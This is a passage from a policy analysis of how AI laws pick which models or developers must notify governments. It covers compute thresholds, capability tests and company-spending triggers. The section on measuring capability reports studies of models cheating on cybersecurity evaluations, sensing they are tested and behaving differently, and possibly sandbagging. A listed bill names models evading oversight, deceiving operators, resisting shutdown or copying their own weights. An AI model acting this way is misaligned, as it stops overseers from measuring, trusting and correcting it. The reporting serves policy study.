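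These are not forecasts of how many notices the EU will receive. Some of the models will never be available in Europe, and when Kumar and Manning wrote, it was unclear whether the Act would cover image and video generators. But they did not count companies that modify existing models, and their database leaves out models that nobody considered notable. For that reason, they think the median is more likely to be too low than too high.

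Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it is weakened by their having used the same years to build the model. The 2024 result is a somewhat better test because they left that year out when fitting the trends, although they still set the size of the year's largest model by hand. Their median for 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted.

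The count for 2025 also fits the forecasts. Epoch AI's public list, whose data run to about mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly halfway between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Even if all 22 were above it, the total of 55 would still be within the forecast range for the end of 2025.

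The list is uncertain, however. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models. Where developers publish too little, it often infers compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tried this on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it got 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

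The same list has only two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Epoch AI forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24. The two forecasts are close, but they use the same database, so any error in it would affect both.

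A list that ends in mid-2025 cannot show whether the forecasts for 2026 were right. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Companies may have done larger runs without publishing enough for anyone to estimate the compute used.

### Keeping a threshold current

Compute thresholds go out of date and may need to be lowered or raised. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more models cross any fixed threshold each year, agencies have limited staff, and society may learn to defend itself against capabilities that once seemed alarming, which are all reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues observe that the right direction depends on whether officials want to see what is new at the frontier or to catch every model that reaches a certain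 level of capability.

The AI Act has elements of both. It targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission has confirmed that this standard will rise over time. But the compute threshold for the legal presumption stays at 10^25 until someone changes it, so each year it covers more models that are well behind the frontier.

A fixed compute threshold is useful because a company can check it before training begins, but it soon becomes outdated, and raising it helps only temporarily. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 47 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2027, about as many as had exceeded 10^25 by the end of 2025. The figures for other years show a similar gap, so raising the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of growth in the number of models above it.

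Setting the threshold relative to the largest existing model would avoid this. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would cover any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at the start of that period. They forecast that it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35 across those years. A narrower rule, with the cutoff at about a third of the largest model's compute, would catch 6 to 8. With Grok 4 as the reference model, the one-tenth threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

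An indexed threshold moves whenever one company trains a bigger model, so a rival's model could drop out of the rule without becoming any less capable. The leading developer could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its largest run, and other companies would find it harder to plan. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend in frontier compute instead of the single largest model, which would reduce any one company's influence. Regulators would still need reliable figures for the biggest runs, which developers often do not publish.

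Scheduled reviews let officials weigh evidence that a formula would leave out, such as gains in efficiency or the results of risk assessments. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles in six months, and a threshold reviewed twice a year would have to allow for that growth in advance. Companies could also time their training runs around the reviews. A large run often lasts two to six months, so the rules could change before it ends.

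Agency discretion is faster because the agency doesn't have to wait for a fixed date. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department a similar power to revise its technical conditions. But an agency with this power may leave an outdated number in place or change it with little warning, and it needs enough technical staff to know when a change is due. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, although they also recommend formal reviews twice a year.

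An agency can combine discretion with a timetable. A company with a duty to notify has to know before training whether it must file, which favours a fixed threshold that the agency reviews on published dates, using the trend in frontier training compute as a guide. Erben and colleagues add that regulators could publish non-binding projections of future thresholds, so that a developer reserving chips for a run next year would have a reasonable idea whether the rule would apply.

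## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

A compute threshold can be useful as long as the models above it are much more likely to be dangerous than the models below it, even if danger does not begin exactly there. Training compute works fairly well for identifying dangerous models that can do something no earlier model could, but badly for models that match them a year or two later using less compute, and for specialised models that never needed much.

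### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They argue that governments should use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that a company's obligations for a model should then generally depend on tests of that model.

They think compute is better than the other available measures for this limited job, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data before training, when there is no model to test. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test result. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, but it could make a model fail a test without making it any less able. Cloud providers can check how much compute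 a customer has used without seeing its data or code.

Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using a chip rental price that they describe as rather optimistic. This protection weakens over time because the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

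The case for using training compute to pick out dangerous models also depends on the claim that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to be riskier.

### What scaling laws establish

Researchers have found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as training compute grows. They call this regularity a scaling law. A simple version is:

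L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Researchers find k and α by fitting a curve to models they have already trained. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%.

Heim and Koessler accept that a model's loss is only loosely related to its abilities, and its abilities only loosely to its risk. Lower loss usually brings greater ability, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, or seemed to because the test gave no credit for nearly right answers. On a few tasks, larger models did worse. Greater ability usually brings more risk, but the harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves, neither of which can be predicted from a scaling law.

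Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the link between training compute and ability in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

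Individual models varied widely around this average, and compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample. Among the major developers' models, after allowing for company and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th. By comparison, the EU and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Compute therefore predicts the average ability of a group of models much better than it predicts the ability of a single model near a threshold. Moreover, MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, and does not directly measure dangerous abilities such as breaking into a computer network.

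### Hooker's critique and the later evidence

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the fullest early critique, Hooker (2024) concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were shortsighted and unlikely to reduce risk. She argued that scaling laws had reliably predicted only loss, and that forecasts of particular abilities had a poor record. Code generation improved predictably with scale, but other abilities improved erratically. A compute threshold would also treat two models with the same training compute as equally risky, even if only one had been trained to behave safely.

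Much of her evidence concerned small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best scores from models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But the laws' thresholds are based on training operations, not parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the 6ND formula it used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. The gain in efficiency is real but much smaller than the parameter counts suggest, and both models were well below 10^25 FLOP.

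Some of Hooker's objections are out of date. In mid-2024 she could say that the thresholds applied to almost no existing models, but a year later Epoch AI listed 33 models above the European threshold. The European Commission has also settled many of the questions about how to count compute that she considered unresolved.

Mertens and colleagues found evidence for both sides of the debate over whether scale still matters. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, but efficiency mattered far more at smaller scales. By the end of the period they studied, a major developer could reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro with a fiftieth of the compute needed at the start.

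Their result for the best models calls for some caution. It relies on an estimate that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used nearly 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B. That would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI could name in September 2026. If the estimate is too high, the share they attribute to compute may be wrong. They also calculated compute with the 6ND formula, which leaves out most reinforcement learning.

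### Better algorithms and better data

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so over time a threshold fixed in FLOP misses models as capable as those it once caught.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP today, and the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year. After t years, a matching model needs:

C(t) = 10^26 / 3^t

This is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. It reaches 10^25 when 3^t = 10:

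t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years, or about 25 months

If the first model appeared in December 2026, a developer could match it below the EU threshold from about January 2029.

The threefold rate is close to several published estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects four of them. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Another is 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

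Estimates that include recent models and post-training are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the existing studies and made a best guess of about tenfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found 16-fold or 60-fold a year for 2023–2025, depending on how it averaged the results. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold.

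| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3× | 25 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (95% interval 1.8–6.3) | 28 (15–48) |
| Price of running open models | 3.2× (90% interval 1.5–6.8) | 24 (14–64) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× (80% interval 2–50) | 12 (7–40) |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× (80% interval 2–200) | 9 (5–40) |

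Ho's tenfold figure is the best current estimate because it draws on the other studies and tries to account for post-training. At that rate, a developer could match the December 2026 model with less than 10^25 FLOP by December 2027. His 80% interval for that date runs from July 2027 to about April 2030. The interval is a personal judgement, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next.

There is little data on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, and a rate fitted to a few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year.

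With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, developers can sooner match a model above the threshold while staying below it themselves. Any improvement in their methods would let them match a model that only just crossed it. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and matching it with less than 10^26 would take about 18 months if training efficiency improved threefold a year, or about eight months if it improved tenfold a year.

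Small developers may gain less from these improvements than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales: the move to the Transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. According to Epoch AI, a modern Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds generally, measured progress would slow once training runs stopped growing.

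*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this evidence as conclusive, which is too strong. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the EU threshold, so any conclusion about larger runs is an extrapolation. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. In any case, a developer training just under 10^25 FLOP has plenty of compute to benefit from methods that work best at scale.

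Heim and Koessler reply that developers can't use falling compute requirements to dodge the rule, because the decline is gradual and a developer can't choose to have better algorithms. The largest developers benefit from the same improvements, so the first model with a new ability will usually still be one of the large ones. A government notified of that model has about a year, at the tenfold rate, before models trained with less compute catch up. That is long enough to prepare defences, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to keep the ability scarce. Barnett accordingly lists the erosion of training thresholds among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI.

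### Compute spent when a model runs

A model can also do better by working longer on each question, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and picking the best. The extra compute this takes is used at run time, so it adds nothing to the training total. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU, US and British schemes all ignore run-time compute. Ansari also suggests, without reporting a measurement, that it might give a system trained with 10^24 FLOP the capabilities that would otherwise take 10^26.

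A 2023 study found that techniques developers apply after the main training run could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Several of these techniques use more run-time compute. Hooker relies on this study, as do Heim and Koessler, who suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future techniques of this kind. Heim and Koessler doubted that such techniques would let small models overtake models trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on large models.

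Results from 2025 do not fit that expectation well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year. GPT-4.5, a very large model without this kind of extended reasoning, scored 2.09. Three of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored 2.16, 2.29 and 2.47 at their highest settings. GPT-5 scored 2.65, and according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it too used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

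Run-time compute explains only part of this. Reasoning models also go through extra reinforcement learning, and at least some of the compute for that counts towards the EU total. A rule that counted only pre-training compute would miss more than the EU rule does. Heim and Koessler recommended such a rule in 2024, when fine-tuning usually added very little to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

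These results still don't show that the leading models fall below the thresholds. If GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, its total was about 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the European threshold and about equal to the American one, so a modest error in the estimate could change whether the American rule applied. The small reasoning models are a greater worry, but OpenAI has not published their training compute, so outsiders cannot tell which of them would have fallen below the thresholds.

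### Distillation

Distillation can keep a capable model below a threshold, as it did for Halden's small model in the earlier example. An early real case was DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. BERT was tiny by current standards, so the compute saving for a frontier model could be quite different.

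A distilled model depends on a more expensive model that someone has already trained. If the government received notice of the original model, it knows roughly what the distilled one might be able to do, but not who made it, what safeguards it has or whether it is in another country. Notice of the original therefore helps a government strengthen its defences against what distilled models might do, but not identify their developers.

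### Specialised biological models

A model that designs proteins may pose a biological risk even if it can't do general tasks such as writing an essay. Heim and Koessler report that such tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Data quality matters more to their performance, and researchers had published little on whether they follow scaling laws. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for such tools, and would leave part of the problem to separate rules for specialised models.

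Hooker found that by mid-2024 one model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded Executive Order 14110's biological threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. The risks from these models did not seem clearly different from those of earlier models. A developer could also avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific text, can work with biological sequences, but the threshold would probably not have applied to it.

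An even lower threshold would cover many more laboratories. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^23 operations cost only about $70,000, which a university research group could afford. A compute threshold also can't separate the few dangerous biology tools from the many harmless ones if both take about the same amount of compute to train.

### Missed models and false alarms

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models, including later models that need less compute, small reasoning models, distilled copies and biology tools. It can also catch large models that turn out to have no worrying abilities. Hooker adds that a model covering many languages needs extra compute for each one, so a threshold may burden developers who serve speakers of less common languages.

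Lowering a compute threshold means fewer dangerous models are missed but more false alarms are raised. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers 24 models by the end of 2026, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers 77. The lower threshold is worthwhile if enough of the 53 extra models are dangerous to justify the burden of covering them all.

That depends on what the law requires of them. Let c be the cost of applying a duty to one model, B the harm that the duty would prevent if the model were dangerous, and p the probability that it is dangerous. The duty is worth applying when:

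p × B > c, or p > c / B

Suppose, with invented figures, that a notice costs $100,000 to prepare and read, and that early warning of a dangerous model prevents $100 million of harm on average. Notice is then worthwhile if at least one model in 1,000 is dangerous. If a licence instead delays each release at a cost of $50 million, and prevents $1 billion of harm when the model is dangerous, it is worthwhile only if at least one model in 20 is dangerous. The licence prevents ten times as much harm but costs 500 times as much, and developers of harmless models pay most of that cost.

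Different figures could reverse the result, especially if a licence could prevent a catastrophe that notice could not. But a false alarm under a notice rule takes some staff time, while under a licensing rule it delays a useful product. Heim and Koessler also conclude that crude measures suit light duties and that stricter duties need higher thresholds. They compare a compute threshold to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of first checking whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level, and carrying out a full risk assessment only if it does.

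Governments can tolerate only so many false alarms, because officials have to read what companies send, and a small staff could overlook the few important notices among the routine ones. A light reporting duty makes a lower threshold more practical, which helps with models just below the line, but a dangerous biology tool trained with 10^22 operations would still fall below any threshold that a general-purpose AI law is likely to set.

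## Could tests of capability or the size of the company set the trigger instead?

Triggers based on capability or company size would both address weaknesses of compute thresholds. A rule based on what models can do could cover the small biology tools that a compute threshold misses, but developers learn what a model can do only late in its development. Lawmakers could also cover every developer above a certain size, whatever its models are like, though a company's size is a poor guide to any single model it builds.

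### Three kinds of capability trigger

The simplest capability trigger is a score on a general benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can give to any model. A law might cover every model that answers more than half the questions in a particular exam correctly. Such tests are usually cheap, and outsiders can repeat them on a released model to check the developer's figure. A developer can also get a rough score partway through training by testing saved copies of the model, and a firm one after post-training. But a general benchmark doesn't measure danger directly, since a model may answer many law and history questions correctly and still be of no use to a hacker.

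A test for a particular dangerous ability comes closer to what governments worry about. Testers might, for example, ask a model to break into a simulated company network. Large developers already work this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes the process in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company identifies a severe risk, sets a capability threshold and tests whether its model has reached it. If the model has, and could enable serious harm, the company adds safeguards. The US pre-release review created in 2026 also relies on a classified test of cyber capabilities.

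Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two thresholds that companies typically use in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. The second, for acceptable training or deployment, helps the company decide whether to pause or restrict its work. A notification rule would naturally use the first, since a government wants to know about the ability before anyone decides what to do about it.

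Full tests of dangerous abilities take a lot of staff time and computation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests that better automated tests and measurements taken during training could show which models need full testing. Halden, which finishes training in June, would probably have firm results in July or August.

Some drafters define frontier models by the danger they pose without specifying a test for it. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from July defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or that someone could modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The wording resembles that of Executive Order 14110 but omits its minimum number of parameters. The bill would cover a small biology model, and it expressly includes systems that combine several models. Because the definition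 contains no score, two honest companies could disagree about whether the same model met it.

A rule can also compare models with one another. The Frontier Model Forum compares a model with those that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly treats a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model can meet one test but not the other when companies hold back their best models. Suppose the best public model a year ago scored 60 on some scale, while a company had an unreleased model that scored 70. A new model scoring 65 would beat every model that had been widely deployed for a year, but it would be more than a year behind the state of the art if unreleased models count.

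Relative triggers don't need constant updating, because the threshold rises as models improve. They are also fairly predictable, because a company that sets out to build the world's best model can expect, before it starts training, that the rule will cover it. However, a model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2026 may still be able to do so in 2028, when the rule no longer covers it because better models exist.

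### Difficulties with measuring capability

A capability trigger cannot provide firm notice before training, because there is no model to test yet. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt, and the law covers any model with at least a 50% chance of succeeding. If testers allow n attempts, the chance that at least one works is:

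P(n) = 1 − 0.8^n

The chance of at least one success is 20% with one attempt, 49% with three, 59% with four and 89% with ten, so a fourth attempt brings the model within the law. Extra thinking time has a similar effect, and so does better scaffolding, the software and tools that developers build around a model. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes scaffolding as a key factor in frontier performance. A law with a capability trigger would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the time, the tools and whether testers should first remove the model's safeguards. Even then, somebody who later spends more than the official testers did may still get better results from the model.

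Some models cheat on tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated at least once. Some looked up answers online or probed the testing software, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Stronger models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones, so a regulator couldn't correct the scores by assuming that they did. AISI uses both human reviewers and an automated monitor to check for cheating, which adds to the cost of each test.

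Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. In January 2025 its creators, Phan and colleagues, reported a best score of 8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The later model could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference would almost certainly still be large without them. A trigger set at 50% would have covered no models when the exam came out, and less than two years later it might have covered models that were no longer unusual. Once all the leading models score close to 100%, the exam can't rank them, so a relative trigger based on it would stop working. This is less of a problem for a trigger based on a dangerous ability. If every new model can break into a hospital's network, governments should be notified of every new model,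 though officials might struggle to read all the notices.

Models may also notice when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported a weakening of several properties that help people oversee AI systems. In the research behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. In one pre-release test, a model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings.

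Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test of whether they respected warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real cases, the models' reasoning included a remark that they were being tested. It also reports that all six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

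The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions, which called for the opposite response. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being evaluated, performance did not change significantly, but it changed a lot when they told models a correct or incorrect purpose. Infobae notes that the match between test and real cases was approximate, and six models is a small sample.

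That study measured conduct, whereas a capability trigger depends on what a model is able to do. The main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that models might do this on tests of dangerous abilities, on human instructions or by their own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Nobody has yet shown how much sandbagging would lower the scores a trigger would use. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator therefore has no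 reliable way to correct a score for test awareness.

For a notice rule, a test score that is too low does more damage than one that is too high. A model that inflates its score by cheating may lead its developer to file an unnecessary notice, which is a modest burden. But if a dangerous model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms, the government may not be notified about it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous property also gives developers a reason not to look for one. Not looking would be especially harmful because the public currently depends on these companies for most of what it knows about frontier risks. A government could require tests, but it would then need another trigger to decide which companies must run them.

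### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave much of this to officials. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9477 on 25 June 2026, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan (2026).

The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have to consult developers and independent experts, and give particular weight to whether a model had the capabilities that the bill requires companies to report. The words "or other" would allow thresholds based on compute or company size. Anyone who modified an existing model so that it crossed a threshold would also count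 as a covered developer.

A covered developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these had occurred:

- A model appeared to be trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or resist being shut down.
- Someone stole the model's weights or made a credible attempt, or the model tried to copy them out itself.
- A model had abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
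- A model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research, in a way that might seriously affect security.
- One of these harms was reasonably likely and only luck, or some other circumstance unconnected with the developer's safeguards, prevented it.

Despite its title, the bill therefore covers abilities as well as incidents. If Halden found on 10 July that its designated model could attack industrial systems, it would have to tell the Commerce Department by 17 July, well before the September release. That would be advance notice in practice, although the bill doesn't require companies to report planned training runs or releases.

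The bill does not require companies to test. It does make testing less risky, because nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the company that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate that company. Officials could still act on the information to prevent a security threat or to enforce the reporting duty. The penalty for breaking the rules could reach $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. Honest reporting would be fairly safe, but a company might never learn anything it had to report if it avoided testing.

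The Secretary would have to pass the most urgent reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. Rep. Moran's office says in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that a report of evidence that a model can improve itself, for example, would qualify. But under the bill, a report qualifies only if there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, so evidence of self-improvement would not automatically qualify.

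### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a developer's spending, rather than measurements of its models, to decide whether the law covers it. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. It counts only work aimed at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. They offer the figure as an example, and a law could use a different amount or count only spending on compute.

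A trigger based on a company's spending can apply before training starts, because companies know their budgets by then. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to last longer than a compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier. Legislators who know little about machine learning can follow spending more easily than training methods, and the law would not cover start-ups.

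Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the law, once it applies, should cover the whole company, because many risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might run hundreds of small models together and get results that none of them could achieve alone. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change constantly and can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. By contrast, regulators can sensibly approve drugs one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

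Covering the whole company also makes it less important to define a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust old ones. Halden might report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in systems it was training, storing or selling. It would report separately on any big decision it made between those dates, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

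A company could try to avoid the duty by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one. An attempt would also be fairly obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

The more serious problem is that a small company may build the dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that powerful abilities might spread until even models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They say they have no very good answer to this, beyond spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special attention, because the newest risks would probably appear in their systems first. That is a good reason to include large developers, but it doesn't help officials find a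 small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would also miss a company that spent $2 billion only on specialised biology models, because those models don't perform a wide range of tasks.

Well-funded new entrants are less of a problem because the trigger includes planned spending. A start-up that raised $3 billion in January and planned to spend half of it that year would be covered immediately. But one that copied a stronger model's abilities through distillation might never come near the threshold.

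### Combining triggers

A law could apply to developers that meet any one of several triggers, or only to those that meet all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both options, along with a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the law. California's law already combines compute with a revenue test for its larger developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, has thresholds for compute, revenue and expenditure. A new Commerce Department official could raise them by regulation, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Raising the thresholds would keep the number of covered developers manageable, but it would not cover a capable model that was already below them.

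The choice of trigger matters most for unusual developers. The table covers Halden and three other invented companies, and it uses a pass in a test of hacking ability as the capability trigger.

| Developer | Compute: over 10^26 FLOP | Capability: passes the hacking test | Entity: over $1 billion a year on AI research | Combined: compute or entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, an established laboratory | Yes (3 × 10^26) | Yes | Yes ($4 billion) | Yes |
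| Birchwell, a new entrant with one large model | Yes (1.5 × 10^26) | No | No ($300 million) | Yes |
| Tarn, a start-up with a distilled model | No (6 × 10^24) | Yes | No ($40 million) | No |
| Osmere, a large firm that runs many smaller models together | No (4 × 10^25) | No | Yes ($2 billion) | Yes |

Birchwell's position is realistic, since by Heim and Koessler's estimate a company can reach the American compute threshold for about $70 million.

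If the law required both high compute and high spending, it would cover only Halden. If either were enough, it would also cover Birchwell and Osmere, neither of which has a model that passes the hacking test. Their notices may still be worth having, because they would take little time to prepare and Osmere's models might do better at hacking as a team than they do one at a time.

Only the capability trigger covers Tarn. A lawmaker could add it as a third alternative, and the text of the rule would then cover all four companies. But Tarn would have to test its own model and report the result, and it might have neither the money nor the desire to do so. If it didn't, the government would have to wait until Tarn released the model and someone else tested it.

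A two-stage rule would make better use of each trigger. A company that used a lot of compute or spent a lot of money would have to send a short notice before training and test the finished model for dangerous abilities. If the tests found any, the company would also have to send a detailed notice before release. Halden, Birchwell and Osmere would all send the short notice, but only Halden would send the detailed one. The duty to test would no longer depend on the test results, so a covered company could not escape the rule by choosing not to test. The rule would still not cover Tarn.

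### How the California report would choose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, sorts thresholds into four groups, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (including training compute), the model itself (such as its test results), or its impact (such as its number of users). The report recommends choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law, such as business size to protect start-ups, or a test for a dangerous ability to prevent its misuse.

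Lawmakers should then consider when each measure can be known, how hard it is to obtain and whether outsiders can check it. Nobody can know a model's impact until people use it, so a threshold based on user numbers can't trigger notice before release, though it may suit rules about a product that millions already depend on. Outside testers can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model, while checking a compute figure may require access to records of the developer's computing resources.

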